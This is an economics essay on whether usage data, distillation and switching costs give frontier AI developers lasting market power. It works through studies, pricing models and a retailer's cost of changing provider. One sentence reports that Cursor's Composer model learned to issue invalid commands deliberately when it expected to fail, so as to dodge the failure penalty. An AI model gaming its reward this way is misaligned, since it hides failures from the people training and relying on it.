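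Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, ran an experiment with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich that announced its closure soon afterwards. Cliqz answered the same 5,000 queries with the same algorithm, each time using a different share of its records of past clicks, from 0.1 to 100 per cent. Assessors who did not know where the results came from rated them for 493 queries. On popular queries, quality stopped improving at about 20 per cent of the data, and Cliqz did about as well as Google. On rare queries, which made up 74 per cent of traffic, quality was still improving at 100 per cent of the data but remained well below Google's.

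Bing has far more data than Cliqz had, and would gain much less from Google's. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimate from Bing's logs that access to Google's data would raise the rate at which users click on its results from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. They also tested whether better results attract users. For some people whom they had paid to try Bing, they reversed the order of its results. Bing's share fell by 3.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, though the data is also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points. In their simulations, giving Bing Google's data barely changes market shares. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. (Three of the five authors have worked at Microsoft Research, and another has been a litigation consultant for Google.)

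The two search studies are compatible. On the curve Allcott and colleagues fit, each doubling of data adds the same number of percentage points. An entrant with a hundredth of the leader's data is nearly seven doublings behind, while a rival with a third of the leader's data is fewer than two behind. If AI follows the same pattern, usage data may hinder newcomers but do little to stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from overtaking one another.

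A lack of user data may also hurt newcomers in AI less than it hurt Cliqz. Cliqz needed records of what people had clicked after the same query or a similar one, and it had almost none for rare queries. A language model can often answer a question that nobody has asked before, because it has learned from a large amount of text.

### What coding tools learn from their users

No published study appears to have measured the whole loop for a language model. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with an experiment on CodeBuddy, a programming tool used at Tencent Cloud. CodeBuddy suggests code, which the programmer accepts, edits or replaces. Dong and colleagues trained a small model on 50,000 examples of the code that programmers finally left in place. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent.

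The team achieved that increase by improving how it selected and cleaned examples while keeping their number fixed, so it does not measure the return to more data. In a separate test on Python code, the model's suggestions matched reference code more and more closely as the team raised the number of examples from 30,000 to 200,000. But an entrant could collect 200,000 examples without an enormous user base. CodeBuddy had about 10,000 daily users, who each sent 273 requests a day, or 2.7 million in total, which would be enough even if cleaning removed most of them. Dong and colleagues call such data a "strategic moat", but they did not study rivals or test whether the better model attracted more users.

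Coding agents produce richer records than code completion does. A trace of an agent's work can show which files it read, what commands it ran, what it changed and whether the user kept the changes, whereas a chat transcript often doesn't show whether the answer was useful.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison with the previous model, the agent's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest but could add up over many rounds. Cursor had earlier used the method for code completion, and reports that the new completion model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.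 Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

Training on usage data can also reinforce unwanted behavior. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, because it then avoided the penalty for failing.

Old records are less useful for this kind of training. Jackson and colleagues want the data to come from nearly the same version of the model they are training, because older data makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. A developer with many users today therefore has an advantage, but it would lose most of that advantage if the users left.

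### Whose data is it?

A developer cannot train on everything that passes through its models. At the end of 2025, the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let them train on conversations from consumer accounts unless the user opted out. Their standard terms for business accounts and paid API use excluded customers' content from training unless the customer agreed. A bank that sends millions of requests a day may therefore bring a developer a lot of revenue but almost no training data. These terms can change quickly, as they did when Anthropic extended training to consumer chats in 2025.

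The company that owns an application may be better placed to collect users' data than the company that supplies the model. Cursor sees what programmers do with its agent, whichever developer's model the agent uses. Cursor says it built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that on an independent coding test, Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, against $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting, and outperformed Opus 4.7 at lower settings. An entrant can therefore gather usage data with an application first and train its own model later.

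In *Layered Data Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) argues that market power increasingly comes from controlling how future data is generated and who can use it, rather than from owning a large stock of data. Coding agents fit this description well, which gives frontier developers a reason to sell their own coding tools instead of leaving the customer relationship to companies like Cursor. Whether control of this data creates a lasting advantage depends on how well developers can manage without it.

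Developers already do much of their training without users' data. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), which proposes that models learn from use, describes the prevailing approach as training on human annotations and in simulated environments. In programming, such an environment might contain a broken program and a set of tests. The model tries to repair the program, and the tests determine its reward, so no customer is needed. Jackson and colleagues say that simulation is still the main way to train coding models, and Cursor attributes part of Composer 2.5's improvement to more complex environments.

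Simulation works less well when success depends on what a person wanted. Jackson and colleagues find a computer much easier to simulate than its user. A test can show that a program runs, but not that the customer asked for something simpler. Model-written text can fill some gaps, though Asoni and colleagues warn that repeatedly training on it may amplify errors. They also judged in mid-2025 that generative AI lacked the strong data feedback of web search, because conversations are too complex to turn easily into automatic improvements. Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that automatic improvement from use is now possible for at least one kind of work.

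The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* calls fears about data in generative AI "unjustified and overstated". As applied to usage data, that is probably right for mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check the answer. It is less convincing for work such as legal drafting, where the best evidence of quality may be the changes an experienced lawyer makes to a draft.

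### Copying what a rival's model has learned

A developer can keep its users' data private, but it has to give customers the outputs of the model trained on that data. An entrant can train its own model on those outputs and acquire some of what the incumbent learned from its users, without having those users. This technique is called distillation. The model that supplies the outputs is usually the stronger of the two, and developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

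Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Assuming for illustration that an average exchange produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million, the answers would have cost about $480,000, which is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic named seven companies and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single campaign.

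The same month, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) made a stronger claim. It described distillation as the core of six named firms' development strategy and said that the practice shortened development and reduced training costs. However, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Counts of exchanges show that copying was extensive, but they do not measure how much it improved the rivals' models, a question in which Anthropic has a commercial interest.

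Developers have tried to stop others from training on their models' answers. A Russian summary of Anthropic's February announcement, published with the original under the title *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, lists software that detects suspicious use, stricter account checks, information sharing with other developers, and changes to products and models that make copying harder. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that direct campaigns may be simple enough to stop, but that preventing firms from buying conversations from third parties is harder. A developer with millions of customers cannot control where all of its model's answers end up.

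Distillation reproduces some of the stronger model's behaviour but not the records behind it, and it can begin only once that model is available. The delay may be short, however. According to the Russian summary, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours. What an incumbent learns from its users may therefore give it an advantage only until a rival has collected the model's answers and trained on them.

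## Switching costs and their effect on prices and entry

A rival that has copied a model's abilities still has to persuade the incumbent's customers to switch. They may refuse even if the two models are equally good, because switching takes time and money.

### What counts as a switching cost

In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) trace Porter's one-time cost of changing supplier to an investment that is useful only with the current seller and that the buyer would have to repeat with a new one.

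Customers also stay with a supplier for reasons other than switching costs. One is search cost, the effort of finding out what is on sale. It affects a first purchase as much as later ones, so even a company choosing its first AI supplier faces it. A customer may also stay because it knows that its present product works but not whether another would. A free trial can resolve that uncertainty, but the customer would still have to move its data and retrain its staff in order to switch.

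A brand preference, unlike a switching cost, is a lasting taste for one product. Suppose a Claude subscriber accepts an offer of three cheap months with Gemini. If she prefers Claude, she goes back when the offer ends. If a switching cost had kept her with Claude, she may now stay with Gemini, because she would face a switching cost to return. Economists try to separate taste from switching costs in a similar way, by following the same households through many price changes.

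Habit is harder to classify. Farrell and Klemperer allow for psychological switching costs and cite evidence that people come to like a product more once they have chosen it. Habit can deter a customer from switching as strongly as a technical obstacle can, though breaking it requires no data transfer or retraining.

A contract can also impose a switching cost, such as a cancellation fee or the loss of a loyalty discount. This cost is a payment between companies rather than work. A rival can reimburse it, and it disappears when the contract ends.

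The effect of switching costs also depends on whether they arise once per supplier or at every switch. A programmer who has learned to use two coding agents can switch between them freely, but a firm that rents equipment has to return one supplier's machines and install another's each time it changes. Farrell and Klemperer call the programmer's cost a learning cost and the renter's a transactional cost. A buyer whose switching costs are mostly learning costs can learn to use two suppliers' products early and then make the suppliers compete for its business.

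Economists usually have to infer switching costs from what people buy, and the results can look odd. Farrell and Klemperer cite an estimate of $3.43 for changing brands of breakfast cereal, more than the price of any of the brands. Picking up a different box takes almost no effort, so most of that figure must reflect habit, or tastes that the method failed to separate out.

### Bargains first, high prices later

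*Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) analyses products that are identical until a customer buys one, after which the cost of switching makes them different. The simplest version of the model has two identical firms, one buyer and two periods, and neither firm can promise in the first period what it will charge in the second.

Suppose it costs either firm $10 a year to serve the buyer, and changing supplier costs the buyer $4. Both firms have a discount factor of 0.9, so they value a dollar next year at 90 cents today.

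It is easiest to start with the second year. The rival will serve the buyer for as little as $10, but the buyer would have to spend another $4 to move. The present supplier can therefore charge just under $14 and keep the buyer, for a profit of $4. In the first year that future profit is worth 0.9 × $4, or $3.60, and each firm will accept a loss of up to $3.60 to win the buyer. Competition pushes the first-year price down to $6.40. The winner's profit over both years is

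−3.60 + 0.9 × 4 = 0

The buyer does no worse either. Without the switching cost it would pay $10 each year, which at the same discount factor is worth $19 today. With the switching cost it pays $6.40 in the first year and $14 in the second, which is also worth $19 today (6.40 + 0.9 × 14). The firms earn nothing extra over the two years, but someone who looked only at the second year would see a price 40 per cent above cost and suspect a monopoly, while someone who looked only at the first would suspect predatory pricing.

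Switching costs can therefore produce fierce early competition without creating any profit for the industry. The $4 is pure gain only for a firm that won its customers before rivals were competing for them, as OpenAI did to some extent in ChatGPT's first months. The prospect of locking in customers also gives a developer a reason to release a product early, as well as at a low price.

Firms may also compete for new customers without offering them low introductory prices. Farrell and Klemperer point out that a very low introductory price can attract people who will leave as soon as it ends, especially if the firm would have to pay them to join. AI assistants already have free versions, so a developer that wants to compete harder for new users may spend the money on advertising instead. A supplier can exploit locked-in customers by lowering quality as well as by raising prices, for instance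 by tightening subscribers' usage limits.

Frontier developers' finances do not clearly show the first half of the pattern, selling below cost. Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion by Mowshowitz's account, while its sales were growing very fast. That seems inconsistent with selling for $6.40 what costs $10 to provide. But the example assumes identical products, and a developer whose model is better for some jobs does not have to sell it at a loss. Cash flow can also include money customers have paid in advance.

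### What changes when the market continues

The $14 price depends on the second year being the last. The rival offers no less than $10 because it has no later years in which to recover a loss. If the market continues indefinitely, a rival that expects to keep the buyer will offer $6.40 in any year, and the present supplier can charge only $6.40 + $4, or $10.40. Farrell and Klemperer give the general formula for the price to an existing customer:

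c + (1 − ρδ)s

Here c is the cost of service, s the switching cost, δ the discount factor and ρ the chance that the buyer is still in the market next period. In the example, ρ is 1.

Biglaiser, Crémer and Dobos prove that if an incumbent faces new entry in every period and all customers have the same switching cost, its total profit is what it would earn if there were only one period. A switching cost of $4 is then worth $4 per customer once, rather than $4 every year. If a dollar next year is worth $0.90 today, this equals a profit of $0.40 a year for ever, starting now (0.40 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 4).

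The number of rivals also affects the prices offered to customers who switch. With only two firms, a customer who leaves one must go to the other, which need not offer its best price. With three or more, at least two firms compete for that customer. Farrell and Klemperer report a model by Curtis Taylor in which these firms bid away all the profit they expect from the customer. Buyers of frontier AI can choose among at least three large developers, so a customer of one should receive good offers from the others.

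Even so, Farrell and Klemperer think Porter is broadly right that switching costs raise profits, as they do in most models more realistic than the simplest one. Firms concentrate on their existing customers and try less hard to win their rivals'. Buyers also respond less to price cuts. In Klemperer's *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (1987), this is because they realise that a firm with more customers will charge more later. The evidence for all this was thin, however, as Farrell and Klemperer knew of no convincing field study of profits, only a supportive laboratory experiment.

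### When switching costs keep entrants out

An entrant can win buyers who face switching costs if its product is good enough. In a market that lasts one year, a buyer with a switching cost of $4 will switch to a product sold at the same price only if it is worth over $4 more to them. Switching costs are therefore a serious obstacle where they are large compared with the differences in quality between products.

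New buyers have no supplier to switch from, and an incumbent may not try hard to win them. Suppose it has 80 attached buyers and 20 new ones arrive this year. Serving each buyer costs $10, nobody will pay more than $14, and the incumbent must charge everyone the same price. If it charges $14 and sells only to its old buyers, it makes $320. If an entrant charges $13.20, the incumbent could undercut it slightly and sell to all 100 buyers, but it would still make only about $320. An entrant that charges slightly less than $13.20 can therefore win all the new buyers and make nearly $64.

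Farrell and Klemperer call this the "fat-cat" effect. The incumbent's high price protects an entrant that stays small. If the entrant has fixed costs of $200, selling to 20 new buyers will not cover them. It would also have to attract old buyers, who will not pay the $4 switching cost unless its price is below $10, where it loses money on every sale. This is why Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, associates the barrier with entrants that need scale in markets that are not growing quickly.

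More new buyers help the entrant, though less than one might expect, because the incumbent also has more reason to compete for them:

| New buyers | Highest price the incumbent will not undercut | Entrant's profit before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $13.20 | $64 |
| 80 | $12.00 | $160 |
| 240 | $11.00 | $240 |

An entrant with fixed costs of $200 can survive if there are 240 new buyers. But no matter how many new buyers arrive, the entrant never makes more than the $320 that the incumbent can earn from its old customers. Klemperer (1987), in *Entry Deterrence in Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, finds that even a small customer base can deter entry, because an incumbent with few customers to protect will respond aggressively.

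*Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs* (Beggs and Klemperer, 1992) extended the analysis to a market that continues indefinitely, with new customers arriving and some old ones leaving in every period. In the model, switching costs raise prices and also make the market more attractive to an entrant. The larger of the two firms charges more and loses market share, so the gap closes quickly. If two equally efficient firms start with 80 and 20 per cent of the market, the leader has less than 65 per cent after one period and less than 57.5 per cent after two.

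Fabra and Garcia, in *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*, also find that a dominant firm gives up market share by charging more. In their model, higher switching costs slow this decline but make competition fiercer once the firms are similar in size. They conclude that switching costs should worry regulators only in concentrated markets. The market for access to language models may still be concentrated. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the market's HHI fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, still above the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

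Entrants in AI cannot count on an incumbent to act as a "fat cat", which keeps its price high to profit from existing customers and leaves new ones to rivals. Developers publish API prices that apply to old and new customers alike, but they can also negotiate with large buyers. An incumbent that can offer new customers a private discount need not leave them to an entrant. A large firm may also undercut its smaller rivals and take the whole market if its size lowers its costs enough, as Farrell and Klemperer acknowledge.

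### Moderate switching costs can lower prices

Beggs and Klemperer assumed that a customer, once attached, never leaves. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, let customers switch when they like another product enough. They used households' purchases of refrigerated orange juice and margarine to estimate switching costs, which came to between 15 and 60 per cent of the price. In their model of competing firms, prices were lower with these switching costs than without them, by as much as 18 per cent in the article as published in 2009.

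Switching costs give a firm a reason to charge its existing customers more, but also a reason to cut its price to gain customers who will be valuable later. When the switching cost is small, the first incentive barely changes the average price, because the firm that has the customer raises its price a little and its rival lowers its own by about as much. The second incentive leads both firms to cut prices to gain or keep the customer, so the average falls. Dubé and colleagues tested this explanation by making the firms in their model ignore the future, and prices then always rose with switching costs.

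When switching costs are very large, the incentive to charge attached customers more outweighs the incentive to attract new ones. In one of Dubé and colleagues' examples, the average price rose above its original level only when the switching cost reached eight times the cost of making the product. This result depends on products that differ from one another, since with identical products they get the $10.40 price of the earlier example. AI models do differ, so a person who pays for an assistant and could switch with a little trouble may well benefit from competition for subscribers. A company that has built its daily work around one supplier's agent is less likely to benefit, because its switching costs are higher relative to the price than those of someone buying orange juice.

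### New buyers and growing customers

Firms usually charge less in a growing market, because the customers they win today will be worth more later. In Beggs and Klemperer's model, prices are lower when the market grows faster. But Viard, in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, found that firms still had an incentive to exploit locked-in customers in the rapidly growing American market for toll-free telephone numbers. Businesses originally had to give up their numbers when they changed telephone company. When new rules let them keep their numbers, AT&T and MCI cut prices, especially on larger contracts, which suggests that lock-in had been keeping prices up.

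The frontier AI market is also growing fast, but how that growth affects lock-in depends on who is buying. A company buying AI for the first time can choose any supplier, while one increasing its spending may already be tied to a supplier.

Existing customers have contributed a great deal to Anthropic's growth. The research firm Sacra reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, meaning that total spending by customers from a year earlier had grown to about nine times its previous level, even after accounting for those who left. The figure does not show what share of Anthropic's growth came from new customers, but it suggests that not all of this growth is open to entrants.

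Growth can also give a customer more reason to switch suppliers. Suppose switching costs a company $50,000 and it spends $10,000 a month on AI. A rival that is 20 per cent cheaper would save it $2,000 a month, so it would recover the cost of switching in 25 months. If its spending grows to $90,000 a month and the switching cost stays the same, it would save $18,000 a month and recover the cost in less than three months.

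Switching costs may change over time. In the theoretical model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), the more a company uses the incumbent's model, the more know-how it gains that is useless with an entrant's, so leaving can become harder even without an exit fee. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the data a supplier stores for its customers can make leaving harder even while token prices fall. The effect of these costs depends on whether they grow faster or more slowly than the customer's bill, and on whether they apply to the customer as a whole or to each task. If a bank has to set up and test every new use of AI separately, it can give the next one to a different supplier with little extra work.

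In a growing market, a leader can also fall behind without losing any customers. Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp that Axios reported in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). This could have happened if OpenAI's customers all stayed and most new buyers chose Anthropic, or if many companies used both. The data therefore show that OpenAI's installed base was not enough to keep it ahead, but they provide little evidence of how hard it was for its customers to switch.

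### When a better model arrives every few months

A one-time switching cost does little to protect a supplier against a much better product. Porter's comparison of the switching cost with the buyer's total gain from moving still applies, but that gain may last only until the current supplier catches up.

A company that spends $100,000 a month on AI might have to spend $60,000 to switch suppliers. If a rival could do the same work for 30 per cent less, the company would recover the $60,000 in two months. Even if its original supplier matched the offer after four months, the company would still be $60,000 ahead.

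If the rival is only 5 per cent cheaper, switching takes a year to pay for itself, so a company that expects its supplier to catch up in four months should stay. Frequent releases therefore produce more offers worth switching for, but also shorten the time for which any one offer stays better. If developers keep overtaking each other by small margins, customers may sensibly wait for their own supplier's next model, and a modest switching cost can keep them with that supplier for years, until a rival offers a large improvement in quality or price.

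Price changes have been large enough to make some customers switch despite the costs of doing so. Du finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. If the decline had been steady, prices would have fallen by about two-thirds each year, and a supplier that left its price unchanged for a year would have ended up charging nearly three times the going rate. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a report that Lindy, a start-up, moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. The paper concludes that switching costs may slow such moves but do not prevent them when the difference in price and performance is large.

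Frequent releases also weaken lock-in because customers can face costs even when they stay with the same supplier. Farrell and Klemperer note that moving between IBM's own computers was costly until the company introduced its compatible System/360 range. Similarly, a company that adopts its AI supplier's new model may have to retest its software. If retesting costs $20,000 and moving to a rival's model costs $30,000, only the $10,000 difference protects the supplier at that point.

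## What it costs a business to change AI provider

Suppose an online retailer uses a model to answer customers' e-mails. The model reads each message, looks up the order, writes a reply and can approve small refunds. The retailer pays $30,000 a month to use it through an API, and a rival developer now offers a cheaper model that seems just as good. The retailer could send the new model a trial request within minutes, but it would have much more to do before letting that model write to real customers.

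### Moving a working product

Providers' request formats are similar enough that an engineer can adapt the retailer's code in a day or two. A router makes even this unnecessary, because it accepts requests in one format and translates them for whichever provider the customer chooses. A company can use an online router such as OpenRouter or run one such as LiteLLM on its own machines. OpenRouter handled 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 and 27 trillion in March 2026, according to *Token Economics for LLM Agents*. Agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so the number of companies using routers has probably grown much less than the number of tokens.

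Prompts are harder to move. The retailer's prompt, the standing instructions it sends with every e-mail, may run to several pages, and its staff will have refined it by trial and error to suit one model. Another model may follow literally an instruction that the old one applied loosely, or repeat apologies in every reply. A router passes the prompt on unchanged, so someone still has to rewrite it.

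That person needs a way to tell whether the new version works. A test set for this product might contain a thousand past e-mails, with the right decision on each refund and notes on what each reply must include. Building one takes weeks if the retailer has never done it, but the retailer can then reuse the tests for every model it considers. In Farrell and Klemperer's terms, building the tests is a learning cost, while running them and studying the failures is a transactional cost that recurs with every switch.

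The model also needs definitions of its tools, which describe what it can use other software to do, such as finding an order by its number. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted, lets the retailer reuse its connection to the order system. MCP does not ensure that the new model will use the refund tool at the right times, so the retailer still has to check. It also does not carry over tools that run on the old provider's machines, such as a built-in web search.

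If the retailer has fine-tuned a closed model, it can't take that model with it, because the provider keeps the weights. It can reuse its training examples to fine-tune the new provider's model, if that provider offers fine-tuning. With an open-weight model, it could take the fine-tuned weights to another host.

Before the retailer can send customers' data to a new provider, its lawyers and security staff have to find out where the provider will process the data, how long it will keep them and whether it will train on them. The new provider bears part of the cost because its staff answer these questions. Using an online router adds work because one more company sees the data. Buying the new model through a cloud company the retailer already uses may save some of this work.

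The costs in this table are invented for illustration:

| Step | Who pays | First move | Later move to a third provider | Does a router or open standard remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request format | Retailer | $2,000 | $0 | A router does |
| Prompts | Retailer | $10,000 | $10,000 | No |
| Tests | Retailer | $25,000 | $5,000 | No, but the tests are reusable |
| Tool definitions | Retailer | $5,000 | $2,000 | MCP removes the rewriting, not the checking |
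| Fine-tuned model | Retailer | $10,000 | $10,000 | No |
| Stored conversations | Retailer | $1,000 | $1,000 | No, but keeping its own copies helps |
| Security approval | Mostly retailer | $12,000 | $12,000 | No |
| Total | | $65,000 | $40,000 | |

A rival that charges 20 per cent less would save the retailer $6,000 a month, so the first move would pay for itself in about 11 months and the later one in less than seven. A new provider can shorten these periods by offering free usage or lending engineers.

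The retailer would have to do some of this work even if it stayed, because it would also need to test its present provider's next model. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that revenue was new, however. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts first-half sales at 14 times those of a year earlier. If sales grew at a steady pace, they nearly quadrupled in six months, so customers' spending six months earlier would equal about a quarter of the third-quarter total. Older models brought in less than a fifth of that total, so at least some of the earlier spending must have moved to a new model or stopped.

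### Prompt caching and long conversations

The table shows a low switching cost for stored conversations, but some of the strongest claims about lock-in concern them. A model keeps no memory between requests, so it must process the whole conversation again to answer each new message. Providers reduce this work with prompt caching, which stores the results of earlier processing for a while. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the provider reuses the stored results and charges much less for that part. These results are the internal numbers of one model, so a different model cannot use them.

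Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, measured what a customer loses by leaving a provider that has cached its history. They sent identical histories of 10,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens to a DeepSeek model that had already cached them and to an Alibaba model that had not. They tested each length twenty times, with a new marker in every sentence so that Alibaba's cache could not recognise text from earlier rounds. Alibaba's charge was about 13 times DeepSeek's for the shortest history and 26 times for the longest.

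Most of that difference came from DeepSeek's discount for cached text. At 100,000 tokens, Alibaba's full input price was about 20 times DeepSeek's cached price, and Alibaba's system split the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens, which together would make Alibaba about 28 times as expensive. The measured ratio was nearer 25 because DeepSeek charged its full price for the new question and the answer. When DeepSeek had to process the history without a cache, Alibaba was 44 to 47 per cent cheaper. A customer who switched was therefore losing DeepSeek's discount, not paying a surcharge for being new to Alibaba.

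At Alibaba's listed price of 0.8 yuan per million tokens, sending even the longest history cost only about three US cents. A frontier model costs more. At $5 per million tokens, with a 90 per cent discount for cached text, 200,000 tokens would cost $1.00 without a cache and $0.10 with one. Moving the conversation to a new provider would then cost an extra $0.90, but only once, because the new provider would cache the text too.

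A company can avoid even this by letting its old provider finish existing conversations and sending new ones to the new provider. The old provider's advantage also disappears by itself, because storing a cache takes up memory. Lu and colleagues put the stored results for a 64,000-token text at about 1.9 gigabytes, for a model small enough to run on a laptop. Providers therefore usually delete a cache after minutes or hours without use. If one of the retailer's customers replies a week later, the old provider has to process the whole conversation again at full price, just as a new one would.

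Caching matters more to a company that switches providers constantly. A router that sent each message to whichever provider was cheapest at that moment would keep losing the caching discount. It would usually do better to choose one provider for each conversation.

Delay can be a bigger problem than price. With the longest history, Alibaba's model took 70.6 seconds to start answering without a cache, while DeepSeek's took 1.5 seconds with one. But Alibaba's model still took 41.4 seconds with the text cached, so more than half of the wait was due to slow service and would have continued after the move.

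### Hidden reasoning and stored state

Besides caches, which save money, providers hold material that can affect the quality of the answers. Many models reason at length before they reply, and the largest developers do not show customers that reasoning in full. An article from Mozilla.ai, *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, argues that this ties customers to their provider. Developers using OpenAI's API can let OpenAI store a conversation, or they can store it themselves and send it back with each request, with the reasoning encrypted. Either way, only OpenAI can read the reasoning, or the condensed record that its system can make when a conversation becomes too long. The article says that Anthropic and Google also encrypt their models' reasoning.

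Mozilla.ai develops Otari, a tool for managing models from several providers, so it benefits if developers worry about lock-in. But the providers' own developer guides, as of the end of 2025, support the claim about reasoning. OpenAI offered "encrypted reasoning" to customers who did not want their conversations stored. Anthropic explained that the full reasoning came back encrypted in a field called a signature, and Google described "thought signatures" in much the same way. Google also explained that developers could continue a conversation begun with another model by putting a placeholder where the signature would be, so a business can move the visible conversation without the hidden reasoning behind it.

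Losing that reasoning can hurt an agent in the middle of a task. According to the Mozilla.ai article, OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 Sol model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to work out. When the model kept its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condensed long histories, its score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. Changing provider causes this loss only in tasks already in progress, which a company can usually finish before it moves. An agent that starts a new task with Google can build up and keep its reasoning there.

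A company that has to switch models halfway through a task can give the new model a written summary. Lu and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the summary must be thorough. In questions about legal contracts, condensing the irrelevant parts barely changed the quality of the answers. But in 100 artificial agent transcripts, deleting any one of the agent's early observations reduced its success rate from 100 per cent to 1 per cent or less.

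A provider may store data that lasts longer than a single task, such as an agent's notes about each customer, the company's uploaded documents and an index for searching them. The notes become more useful over the years, but according to the Mozilla.ai article, developers cannot easily export individual facts from a provider's memory system. A business can avoid this problem by keeping the notes in its own database and sending the model the relevant ones. That takes more engineering at the start, so a company in a hurry may prefer the provider's ready-made memory.

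### What customers have signed

A contract can keep a business with an AI provider even when its software could switch immediately. The best public evidence on contract terms is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26. Businesses that pay by usage brought in $13.1 billion, or about 80 per cent, of its $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of the year. Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts with no long-term commitment, which let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

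Anthropic has been trying to make switching more expensive by offering businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel, with a fixed minimum spend. It has a strong reason to do so because it has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, much of which it must pay for whether or not its customers need it.

Suppose the retailer agrees to spend at least $300,000 a year for two years. If it leaves after the first year, it still owes $300,000, so a rival would have to charge nothing and cover the moving costs just to match the cost of staying. The commitment covers only the minimum, so if the retailer's needs grow to $500,000 a year, it can buy the other $200,000 of service from anyone.

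Such contracts do not yet cover most of Anthropic's sales. In June 2026, according to Kahn, it had about $10.8 billion of signed business still to deliver, or about four months of revenue at the first-half rate. Some buyers are wary of long commitments. Michael Levine, the finance chief of Fireblocks, told Axios, "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space". Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises corporate buyers to resist long-term contracts.

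If token prices keep falling as fast as Du estimates, committing to a provider in return for 15 per cent off today's prices will be a bad deal within months. A 15 per cent discount on whatever the provider charges later could be a good deal, though the customer would still run the risk that the provider's models become uncompetitive.

### Selling tokens and selling agents

Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, argue that AI developers will struggle to make lasting profits from APIs, but may succeed with agents that customers find hard to replace. They begin with the Bertrand paradox, a standard result in economics. Firms that sell identical products and compete on price undercut each other until the price only just covers the cost of producing one more unit.

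Narayanan and Kapur think model APIs come unusually close to these conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer models of similar quality, and public benchmarks make the similarity easy to see. The companies also have similar costs, can serve customers anywhere, and can change their prices at any time. Narayanan and Kapur add that routers have removed most of the trouble of moving between APIs.

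This last point is too strong for a company like the retailer, because a router saves it only $2,000 of the $65,000. But the remaining costs still would not support a large profit margin. Once the retailer has its tests, a move costs $40,000. Spread over two years, that is about $1,670 a month, so its provider could charge only 5 or 6 per cent more than an equally good rival before moving became worthwhile.

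Margins that thin would not pay for the investment in AI. Narayanan and Kapur cite estimates that companies will have put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover this in five years at a net margin of 5 per cent, the industry would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year, and the higher figure is about a quarter of world GDP. Narayanan and Kapur also looked at six older industries that needed heavy investment, including railways, electricity and airlines, and found that most of the builders ended up with thin margins or went bankrupt. Cloud computing was an exception. Its providers protected their profits with fees for moving data out, minimum-spending contracts and services that work only on one company's cloud.

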